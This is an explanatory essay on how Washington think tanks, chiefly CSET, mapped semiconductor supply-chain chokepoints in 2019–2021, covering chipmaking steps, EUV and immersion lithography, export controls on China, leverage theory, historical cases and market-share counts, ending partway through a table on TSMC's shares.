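# How Think Tanks Mapped Semiconductor Chokepoints, 2019–2021

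## How advanced chips are made and which reports are at issue

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon with electrical circuits. The most advanced chips hold billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Cars, phones and missiles all contain chips, but training AI systems requires a narrow class of chips that few companies can design and even fewer can manufacture. Between 2019 and 2021, a group of policy researchers, many of them in Washington, worked out who depended on whom for those chips. They looked for chokepoints, which are inputs that advanced chips require and that only a few suppliers can provide, so the suppliers or their governments can withhold them. Many concluded that the United States and its allies held several chokepoints and could use them to gain leverage over China through export controls (legal requirements to get a government license before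 sending an item abroad).

Much of the work came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It started in early 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Most of its initial funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI.

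### From design to finished chip

An AI chip is a chip specialized for training or running AI systems. CSET's *AI Chips* (April 2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, includes three kinds: graphics processors (GPUs), chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure after purchase (FPGAs), and chips designed for one job (ASICs). All three beat general-purpose processors at AI work by doing huge numbers of simple, identical calculations in parallel and at low numerical precision.

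Huawei's Ascend 910, an ASIC for training, is a useful example because a Chinese company designed it but foreign companies supplied most of what was needed to make it. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) rated it competitive with the leading chips of its kind.

Design begins with a specification of what the chip must do. Engineers turn that into a schematic of connected components, then into a physical layout of transistors and wires, and then check that a chip built to the layout would behave as intended. Until the 1970s, they drew the schematics and layouts by hand. Now that chips have billions of transistors, engineers need chip design software, which the reports call electronic design automation (EDA). Only American firms sold tools that covered the whole design process for a leading-edge chip. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as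 core IP, and Huawei licensed its blocks from the British firm Arm.

The software is hard to replace because TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the three most advanced chip manufacturers, share the details of a new manufacturing process with the American software firms while still developing it. Chinese software firms get those details later, and sometimes incomplete, so their tools lag behind what the best factories can do.

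Huawei had no factory that could make the Ascend 910, so TSMC made it in Taiwan. A chip factory, or fab, starts from a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon that in advanced fabs is 300 mm across. It builds the chips up in layers, dozens of them for a complex design, and each layer goes through roughly the same cycle:

1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material over the wafer.
2. A coating tool spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, on top of the film.
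3. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a plate with that layer's circuit pattern on it. The light changes the resist where it lands, and a developer dissolves the exposed parts.
4. An etching tool carves the uncovered pattern into the film. For some layers an ion implanter drives atoms into the silicon instead, to change how it conducts.
5. Cleaning takes off the leftover resist, and polishing flattens the surface for the next layer.

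Inspection tools check the wafer throughout. The reports call all these machines semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME); "chipmaking equipment" is a plainer term. For *The Chip Choke Point*, an article in The Wire China, De Chant (2021) interviewed an industry consultant who counted more than 500 pieces of equipment in a factory costing $7–10 billion. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take several months.

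The last stage is assembly, testing and packaging. Workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, connect each one to external contacts, seal it in a protective case and test it. This takes a lot of labor and historically added little value, so companies put the work in developing countries, and China became good at it. Khan and colleagues warned against dismissing packaging as easy, because connections between logic and memory had improved far more slowly than transistors, and packaging had started to limit how fast a chip could run.

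The table shows the leading firms that Khan and colleagues listed, mostly from 2019 data, and some of the Chinese firms in each field.

| Step or input | Leading firms | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Mentor Graphics (US, German-owned) | Empyrean |
| Core IP | Arm (UK, Japanese-owned); Synopsys (US) | VeriSilicon |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (US) | HiSilicon (Huawei), Cambricon |
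| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan); GlobalWafers (Taiwan); Siltronic (Germany) | ZingSEMI |
| Photoresists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Ruihong, Kempur |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon (Japan) | SMEE |
| Deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | NAURA, Piotech |
| Inspection tools | KLA (US); Hitachi (Japan) | RSIC |
| Advanced fabs | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | SMIC |
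| Packaging and testing | ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US) | JCET |

### Nodes and foundries

Chipmakers divide manufacturing technology into generations called nodes, which are named in nanometers. Each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as the one before. The 7 nm node arrived in 2018 and the 5 nm node in 2020. The nanometer figure does not measure any particular part of the chip. Intel's 10 nm chips, for example, had specifications close to those of TSMC's 7 nm chips.

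Some companies, such as Intel, design chips and make them in their own fabs. Others, such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, are "fabless", meaning they design and sell chips but pay other companies to make them. A company that makes chips to other firms' designs is called a foundry, and TSMC is by far the largest. The split matters for policy because a country can have many excellent chip designers but no domestic fabs that can make their chips.

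Each node costs more than the last, and engineers learn to run it largely by trial and error, making small adjustments to raise the yield (the share of chips that work). Companies have therefore dropped out one after another. GlobalFoundries, the leading operator of foundries in the United States, announced in 2018 that it would stop at 12 nm. By 2020 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel had any real capacity at 10 nm or below. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, had reached 14 nm but was making just 6,000 wafers a month at that node.

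### Immersion DUV and EUV lithography

Lithography largely determines how small a chip's features can be, and most of the reports treat it as the most important chokepoint. Immersion DUV, which the reports call ArF immersion, shines deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the focus. EUV uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. ASML and Nikon sell immersion machines, but only ASML sells EUV machines.

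The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

feature size = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and K is a factor that export regulations fix at 0.35. The best immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35, so the sum is 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm. The EUV machines of 2020 had an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 14 nm.

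The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, covered lithography machines that could print features of 45 nm or less, and the US list copied this limit. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan 2019) noted that the lists already covered lithography at 45 nm and below, which most readers would take to include immersion machines. Ten months later, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) worked through the formula and found that immersion machines, at about 50 nm, fell just outside the limit. Exporting EUV machines to China required a license, but that entry did not require one for immersion machines.

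A machine with 50 nm resolution can make a 7 nm chip partly because the chip's features are larger than the node name suggests. The fab also splits one layer's pattern across several masks and exposes the wafer once for each. Every extra mask adds time and cost, and all of them have to line up. Khan and colleagues put the practical limit of immersion lithography at the 7 nm node. Mass production at 5 nm requires EUV.

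EUV light is hard to work with. Air absorbs it, so the machine has to run in a vacuum, and no lens is transparent enough to focus it, so the machine uses mirrors. According to De Chant, the machine drops tiny beads of molten tin into the vacuum chamber, 50,000 a second, and hits each one twice with a laser, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off the light. The light then bounces off 11 mirrors, one of which carries the circuit pattern. ASML spent more than 20 years and about €10 billion getting the machine to market, with investment from Intel, TSMC and Samsung, and sold each one for around $120 million. The German firm Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors. Many of ASML's other suppliers (it has about 5,000 in all) are also the only source of what they sell, so copying the machine would mean copying many of them too.

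### Two kinds of dependence

Nvidia and Huawei both designed AI chips and relied on foundries in East Asia to make them. That reliance is good or bad news for Washington depending on the company, and the reports often discuss the two cases together.

The United States is vulnerable because it relies on foreign fabs for advanced chips. In *Semiconductors*, a Congressional Research Service report, Platzer, Sargent and Sutter (2020) wrote that the US share of world fab capacity fell from around 40% in 1990 to 11% in 2019. They described the concern that a trade dispute or a war could cut off production concentrated in East Asia, which would leave fabless American firms with designs but no way to manufacture the most advanced ones. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, added that the Defense Department's trusted-supplier program could no longer get the most advanced manufacturing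 where it relied solely on US-based foundries.

Seen from Washington, China's dependence on foreign chips and equipment was a source of leverage. China imported most of the chips it used, and the fabs it was building to change that ran on American, Japanese and Dutch equipment. Localization (the reports say "indigenization"), meaning replacing foreign inputs with domestic ones, had mostly started with fabs and chip design, which left the fabs dependent on foreign equipment. Of an initial $12.7 billion in Chinese subsidies that Khan broke down, 65% went to fabs and 17% to chip designers, but only 8% to equipment and materials.

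Khan does list these as separate aims, but he argues that export controls on equipment would serve both. He reasons that world demand for chips does not depend on where fabs are, so a fab that China cannot equip will be built in the United States or an allied country instead. Which of these countries gets the fab matters little for keeping China dependent, but it matters for American vulnerability, because a new TSMC fab in Taiwan leaves American companies just as exposed to a war over Taiwan as they were before. Reducing that exposure requires a fab on American soil, such as the small 5 nm plant that TSMC had announced with US government support, and equipment controls don't guarantee one.

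The two cases also differ in who has to act. The United States can subsidize domestic fabs on its own, but no American company makes EUV or immersion lithography machines, so its strongest leverage over China depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments.

### What governments did in 2019 and 2020

U.S. export licensing was permissive at first. In 2018, exporters filed only seven license applications to send chipmaking equipment from the United States to China, and the government approved all of them, according to records Khan used in his October 2020 study.

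In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that US firms may not supply without a license. Officials would refuse licenses by default. Synopsys stopped sending Huawei software updates. But the listing mainly restricted direct exports from the United States, so Huawei could still buy chips that TSMC made in Taiwan.

The Dutch decision came the same year. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, and American officials began lobbying the Dutch government almost immediately, before CSET existed. ASML had an export license but also a backlog, and the license expired before the machine shipped. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited The Hague, where, a former official told De Chant, he pressed the Dutch to stop the sale. A few weeks later a White House official gave the Dutch prime minister an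 intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. By November it had been reported that the government had not renewed the license. This was less definite than a formal ban, though people often call it one. ASML was still saying in early 2021 that the Dutch authorities were processing a request.

In 2020 the Commerce Department closed the Taiwan gap by widening the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. The new rule barred fabs anywhere from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei without permission. Khan thought Huawei might run out of chips. In September 2020 the department told American equipment makers that they needed licenses to supply SMIC, saying that SMIC sold chips to the Chinese military, and in December it added SMIC to the Entity List.

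### The reports and their evidence

The main documents, in order of date:

- January 2019: James Lewis's *Learning the Superior Techniques of the Barbarians*, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A narrative account of China's pursuit of a chip industry of its own.
- January 2019: Matheny (2019), in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, answered a Commerce Department request for comments by urging controls on equipment and advising against them on AI chips and most AI software. Argument, market shares and one past case.
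- December 2019: Khan's short CSET memo on lithography. Market shares, company accounts and what he called preliminary analysis of China's prospects.
- February 2020: Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, expanded Matheny's letter for CSET. The same kinds of evidence.
- April 2020: CSET's report on AI chips. A technical review and estimates of what older chips would cost to use.
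- April 2020: Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, put the equipment argument in short form for the Brookings Institution. Supplier counts and reasoning.
- August 2020: the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Control Reforms and China* (2020). Legislation, regulations and licensing practice.
- October 2020: Platzer and colleagues' survey of the industry for Congress. Official and industry statistics.
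- October 2020: Khan's CSET study of US chip exports to China. Control lists, trade data and licensing records.
- January 2021: Khan and colleagues' CSET map of the supply chain. Company accounts and market-research data, with the authors' own ratings of each country.
- January 2021: Khan's companion brief on export controls. The same map, plus estimates of what various controls would achieve and cost.
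- March 2021: CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. An assessment of Chinese equipment makers, an estimate of how many Chinese nationals work for their foreign rivals, and judgment about how know-how spreads.
- April 2021: BCG and SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), from the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. Industry data and consultants' modeling, from a trade body whose members had sales in China to protect.
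- June 2021: interface's *China's semiconductor ecosystem* (2021), which the German think tank, then called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, produced with the China institute MERICS. A review of China's position at each production step, with Chinese policy documents among its sources.

Khan wrote or co-wrote at least six of these. Flynn gives the same national shares of the equipment market as Matheny, who took them from a 2016 Commerce Department report. Agreement among the CSET papers therefore largely reflects the work of a single team rather than independent findings.

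## When a dominant supplier has leverage: theory and past cases

The CSET papers devote far more space to who supplies what than to why a dominant supplier should have power over its customers. Khan covered the theory in one endnote in his December 2019 memo, which he reused almost word for word in January 2021. The endnote cites two academic papers, one on networks and one on what makes a good "strategic".

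### Hubs and chokepoints

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that globalization often concentrates power, though many scholars had expected it to spread power by giving each country more partners to deal with. Newman teaches at the Georgetown school that houses CSET. The argument starts with how networks grow. A newcomer tends to connect to the members that already have the most connections, which makes those members more attractive to the next newcomer. Eventually most of the traffic runs through a few hubs, and leaving a hub puts a member at a disadvantage unless everyone else leaves too. Businesses build hubs to save money, but a government with authority over one can use it against other countries.

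A government can read the information that passes through a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws that let the government give it orders. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

Farrell and Newman tested the idea on two networks. SWIFT is the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its allies could monitor it and exclude banks from it, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the US government could get information from American companies and exchanges that carried much of the traffic, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them shut other countries out.

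They did not test the theory on supply chains. A footnote mentions "anecdotal evidence" of similar processes there and cites a 2018 news story about Huawei. So Khan was applying the theory to chips, a field they had barely examined.

A lithography machine may also not be a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense. They distinguish their theory from an older, simpler idea, in which one country needs a good from another and can't buy it elsewhere. China's need for ASML's machines looks more like the older idea. A bank joins SWIFT largely because other banks use it, whereas a fab buys from ASML because nobody else can build the machine. Replacing SWIFT would require persuading thousands of banks to move, but a replacement for ASML in China would need only a few customers once someone had built a machine that works, which is very hard.

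Even for true hubs, Farrell and Newman claim only that the advantage resists change in the short to medium term. They note that Britain nearly monopolized the communications behind international trade before the First World War and planned to exploit this in wartime, and that Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. In their abstract, they write that scholars need to better understand, among other things, the "potential overuse" of such tools and how targets respond.

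### Strategic assets and low price elasticity

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, asked which goods deserve the attention of a country's top leaders. They were both at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe directed. Their answer is a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the good's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit to the country that the firms or military branches handling the good don't take into account. Nationalization is the extent to which that cost or benefit falls on one country and its allies rather than equally on their rivals. The three terms are multiplied, so if any of them is zero, the product is zero. Infantry platoons need machine guns, for example, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so machine guns aren't strategic in this sense.

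Ding and Dafoe say a good can be strategic if its industry has such high barriers to entry that early leaders keep their lead, if it improves many other industries, or if a country depends on a handful of foreign suppliers for it. They think chips have met all three criteria. CSET relied on the dependence argument, in which a company that imports chips considers its own price and delivery date but has little reason to protect its country against a cutoff.

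Khan quotes their then-unpublished paper as saying that such goods have "low price elasticity" of both supply and demand. Price elasticity is the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. If a 10% price rise cuts purchases by only 1%, the elasticity of demand is −0.1, which is low, and the buyers evidently can't do without the good. But the supplier has little power over them if others can supply the good instead, so the elasticity of supply has to be low as well.

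China dominates production of gallium, a metal used in some specialized chips, yet in January 2021 Khan rated a Chinese export ban as only a moderate risk. Other producers were probably limiting output because of a surplus, and the world could produce several times as much gallium as it did. On this reasoning, a country can have a huge market share without having much leverage.

Elasticity depends on how long people have to adjust. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. A British blockade cut Germany off, but German chemists had a synthetic replacement. Ding and Dafoe note that Germany might have lost the war much earlier without it. Khan himself relies on long-run adjustment when he expects fabs elsewhere to replace Chinese ones. A Chinese toolmaker would have the same years to adjust, though it would have a harder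 problem to solve. Khan offers no measured elasticity for chips or equipment, so calling it "low" is a judgment, mainly about the near term.

Ding and Dafoe add two warnings, one of them about labels that are too broad. In 1986 the US government treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many ordinary machine tools came from all over the world. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that would have made the United States less dependent on Japan. The real dependence was in narrow categories, such as grinders for ceramics. CSET mostly avoided this mistake by naming particular machines.

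Their other warning is about chipmaking equipment. American firms had about half the world market, in an industry where current revenue helps firms stay ahead. Withholding equipment would exploit China's dependence, but it could also shift sales in China to European and Japanese competitors. Khan argued that the supplier countries should impose controls only if they acted together.

### Four marks of a robust chokepoint

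In an endnote to his January 2021 brief, Khan lists four things that make a chokepoint more robust:

- The item is tangible and difficult to steal or copy.
- It is expensive.
- Producing it takes people with implicit know-how, the sort that they learn by doing the work.
- Few suppliers make it, especially where natural economic forces such as economies of scale and high capital costs keep newcomers out.

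He gives no source for the list and doesn't explain it. Most of it is common sense, though it isn't clear why a high price matters. Perhaps expensive things are harder to smuggle and stockpile, or perhaps the price is a sign of how hard they are to make. Here is how three of the inputs do:

| Mark | Lithography machines | Chip design software | Photoresists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to steal or copy | Yes. They are large, easy to damage, and usually need the seller's help to install | No. Customers often run it on their own computers, and piracy is rampant in China | Unclear |
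| Expensive | Yes. An EUV machine costs over $100 million | Costly to write, nearly free to copy | No. One trade estimate put the whole market at $1.6 billion |
| Needs tacit know-how | Yes. EUV took a decade to go from the first sale to mass production | Yes, including close work with fabs | Probably, on little evidence |
| Few suppliers | ASML for EUV; ASML and Nikon for immersion | American firms, with 96% of the market | Firms in Japan, the United States and South Korea |

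Lithography machines are the strongest case for supplier leverage. One partial exception is that former ASML employees passed some of the company's intellectual property to XTAL, a Chinese lithography firm. Khan would say this matters less than it seems to, because he wrote in his 2019 memo that China's critical bottleneck was know-how, not blueprints, funding or products to take apart. If he's right, stolen drawings aren't enough to build the machine. But he based this on CSET's own analysis and conversations with unnamed experts, so a reader can't check it.

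Design software comes from a near-monopoly, but it can be pirated, so Khan made controls on Chinese chip designers' software a backup option. However, a foreign fab may refuse a design made with pirated tools because of the legal risk, and the tools need a separate file of process data for each fab and node, so an old pirated copy won't work for a new process. Khan also suggested that software firms could run their tools from U.S. data centers, which would leave customers with less to pirate.

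A ban on photoresists might work fastest, even though they look like the weakest of the three, because a fab uses them up continually. Khan compares them to ink cartridges. A lithography machine that a Chinese fab already owns, by contrast, keeps printing chips for years after the seller stops shipping new ones. The four marks don't cover speed, so they are a better guide to how long a chokepoint will last than to how much a cutoff would hurt in the short term.

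### The argument in seven steps

Nobody at CSET set out the case as a numbered argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. *Advanced AI needs advanced chips.* The relevant evidence is engineering data and estimates of what it would cost to use older chips.
2. *Advanced chips need particular inputs, above all immersion and EUV lithography machines.* Physics and the practice of working fabs bear on this. The boundary can shift a little: most chipmakers adopted immersion at 45 nm, but Intel managed that node with older machines by exposing each layer more than once.
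3. *Only a few firms, in the United States and allied countries, sell those inputs.* Market-share counts can support this directly.
4. *China will not be able to make them itself for a long time.* The evidence is expert forecasts, plus the record of Chinese toolmakers.
5. *The supplier governments will refuse to sell, together and for years.* This depends on law and diplomacy.
6. *If China can't equip advanced fabs, it will keep buying advanced chips from abroad.* The support is mostly economic reasoning about where new fabs would go.
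7. *So denying China the equipment preserves leverage over its chips.* Past cases matter most here, because they can show whether leverage survives being used.

CSET's most detailed work went into counting suppliers, which supports one step of the argument. The claim about governments had much less evidence behind it. Khan could point to the Dutch decision on EUV and to an earlier agreement between the United States and Japan on supercomputer exports, but he also wrote that the Dutch might not agree to strict controls, and he drew up options that didn't require them to. For the claim that China would go on buying, he quoted ASML's chief executive, who predicted that the company would sell whatever it couldn't sell to China to customers in other countries. The executive had a direct interest in reassuring people about ASML's sales, though his logic is sound if world demand for chips holds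 up.

"Leverage" can mean the power to bargain or the power to deny. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence in terms of gaining "a bargaining advantage", which suggests getting the other side to do something. Khan proposes one bargain of this sort, in which the United States would offer to drop its stricter equipment controls if China ended its chip subsidies. But he mostly wants to deny China the machines whatever it does, to keep it dependent on imported chips. The supplier countries could then refuse chips to particular users, such as the Chinese military, and sell to everyone else. This approach gives up most of the machines' bargaining value and gives China a strong reason to build its own machines.

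The plan depends on continuing to sell to everyone else. Khan estimated that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Chinese subsidies came to about $15 billion a year. As long as sales continue, most of that spending goes to firms outside China. A broad chip ban would push it toward Chinese firms and help them more than the subsidies had. A lower estimate in his notes, which excludes chips that China re-exports inside finished products, comes to less than $100 billion a year, which would still be several times the subsidies.

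Refusing chips to the military alone is difficult because armies buy so few. The US Defense Department uses less than 1% of the world's chips, and Khan doubted that China's military used much more. A small, inefficient fab could perhaps supply that, so he also wanted to keep controls on slower machines that draw circuits with an electron beam. Training a large AI system is a better target because it takes big clusters of powerful chips. But he pointed out that a Chinese buyer could avoid export controls by setting up a shell company and renting the chips through an American cloud provider.

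### What happened when suppliers used their leverage

The reports mention a number of past cases, mostly in endnotes and each to support a particular point. These cases aren't a representative sample. The account below relies on Khan's summaries of government studies and news reports, and he was recommending a policy.

The clearest failure is American controls on satellites. Khan, citing a 2014 Commerce Department assessment, says that when the United States restricted satellite exports on its own, companies in allied countries began building satellites for the customers American firms could no longer serve. Some suppliers left out American parts and sold "ITAR-free" products, named after the US arms-export rules they were avoiding. Using this leverage therefore weakened it, and American firms lost business.

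How far this concern applies to chipmaking depends on the machine. American firms already had capable Japanese competitors in many kinds of deposition and inspection tools, and by early 2021 some American equipment firms had begun moving supply chains abroad in response to unilateral US controls. The satellite case looks like a good guide for those tools. EUV is different because ASML had no competitor that could take its orders. Dutch and Japanese controls together would also have left China without an alternative supplier of immersion machines.

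China's national supercomputer centers are a more awkward case for the CSET argument. The United States stopped them from buying Intel chips. This was almost exactly the kind of control that the equipment policy was supposed to make possible, in which finished chips are refused to state users but sold to others. The centers bought Chinese-designed processors instead, which gave Chinese chip designers a customer. One of the resulting machines, Sunway TaihuLight, was the fastest in the world in June 2016.

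The centers could switch, however, only because somebody was able to manufacture the replacement chips. Khan thought they might have been made in China. If Chinese fabs had lacked the equipment and foreign fabs had refused the work, a good Chinese design would have been useless. He took the case to show that governments should control an item only when China can't produce it. That seems right, but it means that a chip ban's effectiveness depends on the accompanying controls on equipment and foreign fabs.

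China was the dominant supplier of rare earths, a group of metals with many industrial uses, including some in chipmaking. When it briefly curbed exports in 2010, it had 97% of the world's primary production. By 2018 its share was down to 71%. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened that year and soon accounted for 12% of production. China's share fell after it used its leverage, but a before-and-after comparison over eight years can't show how much of the fall came from the curbs.

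The 71% figure covers only mining. According to Khan, China still processed virtually all of the world's mined rare earths, including those from American mines, and large-scale US refineries might not open until 2022 or later. So China's leverage weakened in mining but not in refining, and it used its control of minerals again when it retaliated against US controls after 2023. This fits the four marks fairly well. Several countries have deposits, and Mountain Pass had once produced most of the world's supply, whereas refining capacity takes years to rebuild. Lithography is surely more like refining than mining, though no country had a disused EUV factory to reopen.

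Japan's dispute with South Korea involved the chip industry itself. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Its leverage took effect quickly, as one would expect with materials that a fab uses up, and put Samsung's fabs in jeopardy. South Korean chip firms' share of the world market fell from 24% to 19% between 2018 and 2019, but Khan attributes most of that to a drop in memory-chip prices.

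Japan lifted the photoresist controls in December, after about five months. By then, South Korean companies were finding other foreign suppliers of hydrogen fluoride and developing their own replacements, so Japan's leverage over that material had started to weaken. China would probably have found this harder. South Korea could test new materials in some of the world's best fabs and buy from foreign suppliers that had no dispute with it. If Japan, the United States and South Korea had all refused to sell photoresists to China, its fabs would have had few other suppliers. Still, a supplier that restricts sales should expect the customer to start looking for alternatives within months.

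Khan also argues that even a temporary cutoff could do lasting damage, because closed fabs are expensive to restart and engineers stop building up skills. His example is the F-22 fighter. The United States stopped making it in 2011 and found in 2017 that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of what it had cost to procure 194 of the aircraft. The example is useful for showing the cost of stopping and restarting production, but it is weak evidence of leverage because no foreign supplier had withheld anything.

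The Soviet Union is in some ways the closest match to China, because it was a large rival state that was behind in chips and wanted Western equipment. In December 1986 the CIA estimated that Soviet chipmaking was eight to nine years behind. It also estimated that without access to Western technology, the lag would have been a decade longer, and the Soviets would have made 75% fewer small and medium chips and at least 90% fewer large ones. Khan presents this as a case where equipment controls could have succeeded with stricter enforcement.

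These numbers are an intelligence agency's estimate of something that didn't happen, and they are larger than one might expect. The CIA thought Western equipment met at most a third of Soviet production needs, so losing it might have cut production by about a third. The larger figures could still be right if Western machines did steps that Soviet ones couldn't, or if the loss of other Western know-how accounted for the rest.

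The Soviet Union evaded the controls on a large scale, spending $2 billion between the early 1970s and 1986 on more than 3,000 pieces of Western equipment, enough for 24 fabs. Each piece cost less than $700,000 on average, whereas one of ASML's EUV machines cost well over a hundred times as much, before adjusting for inflation. EUV machines are also room-sized and need ASML's engineers to install them, so they are much harder to divert through a front company. Khan reported no precedent for anyone diverting chipmaking equipment within China. The West never managed to apply its leverage over the Soviet Union fully, so that leverage doesn't seem to have worn out through use. The West had a better chance of applying it fully against China if the suppliers' governments agreed, because there were only a few large suppliers.

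## Counting suppliers: the market-share maps

The claim that only a few firms in friendly countries could supply China is the easiest part of the CSET case to check, because it only requires counting. Khan and colleagues made the most thorough count in January 2021. They calculated each country's share of sales at each step from company accounts and market research. For fabs, they also counted wafers, using a database of the world's fabs kept by SEMI, a trade association for fab suppliers.

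With a few exceptions, the maps counted a firm's sales toward the country where it is headquartered, wherever its factories are. This choice affects nearly every number below.

### Where the 39% comes from

The broadest finding was that American firms contributed 39% of the total value of the semiconductor supply chain. Firms from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Europe contributed another 53%, and Chinese firms 6%.

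To get these totals, Khan and colleagues had to divide the $444.5 billion in 2019 sales among the production steps. Companies such as Intel design and make their own chips and don't report the two activities separately, so the team estimated the split from fabless firms, which design chips and pay foundries to make them. Fabless firms sold $106.6 billion of chips and paid foundries about $59.5 billion, or 56 cents for every dollar of sales. Applying the same ratio to the $337.9 billion sold by firms with their own fabs gave another $188.6 billion of fabrication. The team added the two fabrication figures, estimated packaging and testing at $53.4 billion, and counted the remaining $143 billion as design.

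"Design" here therefore includes much besides design, such as a fabless firm's marketing and profits, as well as any error in the fabrication estimate. BCG and SIA credited design with 50% of the value and fabrication with 24%, compared with roughly 30% and 38% for Khan and colleagues.

This looks like a serious disagreement, but it barely affects the totals. Putting BCG and SIA's weights on CSET's country shares moves the United States from 39% to about 41% and Taiwan from 12% to about 10%. What matters much more is where the work happens. American firms had 33% of the fabrication market, but Khan put only 10% of the world's fab capacity on American soil. Using the lower figure for fabrication would cut the American total to around 30%. (That is a crude calculation, since one figure measures money and the other wafers.)

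The 39% American share of the chain's value is a poor measure of leverage, because an input can make up little of the final product's cost and still be indispensable. American firms had 96% of the market for chip design software, but the software accounts for just 1.5% of the chain's value, so this near-monopoly contributes only about 1.4 of the 39 percentage points. EUV machines brought in $3.1 billion in 2019, less than 1% of what the world spent on chips, yet Khan and colleagues put advanced lithography machines, especially EUV, at the top of their list of chokepoints for China.

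The 96% also depends on definitions. It includes Mentor Graphics, which had 15% of the market and belonged to the German company Siemens. Counting by owner would lower the American share to about 81%. Pooling the software with core IP would lower it to about 80%. For export controls, 96% is probably the better number because Mentor was still based in the United States.

### Who could control what

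Khan and colleagues counted something as a chokepoint only if the United States and its allies were the only producers and China had little or no ability to make it. They rated each country's ability from minimal to high, using their own judgment rather than a formula. They usually gave reasons, so readers can dispute the ratings.

In his companion brief, Khan listed the chokepoints with the smallest group of countries that could control each one. This is the most useful table in any of the reports, because it shows whose agreement Washington would need. About half of the entries:

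| Item | Smallest group able to control it | Did controls already limit China's access in January 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Yes |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan | No |
| Tools that coat and develop resist for those machines | Japan | No |
| Photoresists for those machines | Japan, US, South Korea | For EUV only |
| Leading-edge photomasks | Japan, US, Taiwan, South Korea | For EUV and some chips |
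| 300 mm wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | No |
| Atomic layer etching tools | US, Japan, UK | No |
| Advanced chemical vapor deposition tools | US, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea | Some types |
| Wafer inspection tools | US, Japan | No |
| Fabs for advanced chips, typically 16 nm or below | South Korea, Taiwan, US | Some designs |
| GPU designs | US | No |
| Core IP | US, UK | Some designs |
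| Chip design software | US | No |

The full table has 26 entries. The United States could control only four of them alone, all in chip design: design software and the designs for GPUs, FPGAs and the main type of PC processor. For seven others, including both kinds of advanced lithography machine, the smallest group of countries that could control supply doesn't include the United States. Japan is in 17 of the groups, only two fewer than the United States. The United States could therefore use few of the chokepoints without Japan, although people often describe them as American leverage.

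BCG and SIA instead counted the points in the supply chain where one region had over 65% of the world market. They found more than 50, and added that the risk varied from one point to the next. This test would miss a market that the Netherlands and Japan split evenly, even though together they could shut China out of it. It would also include a product that other regions could easily learn to make, if one region had over 65% of the market.

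A December 2019 figure put six firms' share of the chipmaking equipment market at 78%. The shares of the six equipment makers Khan listed in January 2021 (Applied Materials, ASML, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research, KLA and Nikon) add up to 67%. The firms and years may differ, but a narrower definition of equipment in the earlier figure would be enough to explain the gap. CSET put equipment spending in 2019 at $77 billion, including $10.6 billion for packaging and testing machines. If the 67% is a share of all equipment spending, and the six firms sold hardly any packaging or testing machines, then the same sales make up 78% of spending on fab equipment alone.

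### The denominator problem

TSMC is the best example of how much a company's market share depends on the total it is measured against. In Khan's list of major firms, it has 8% of the world's fab capacity, less than Samsung's 12%. Someone who saw only that number might think TSMC was a middling company.

| Share | Of what |
|---|---|
| 8% (TSMC) | All fab capacity, for every kind of chip |
| About 24% (TSMC) | Fab capacity for logic chips, the ones that calculate |
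| About 29% (TSMC) | Foundry capacity for logic chips |
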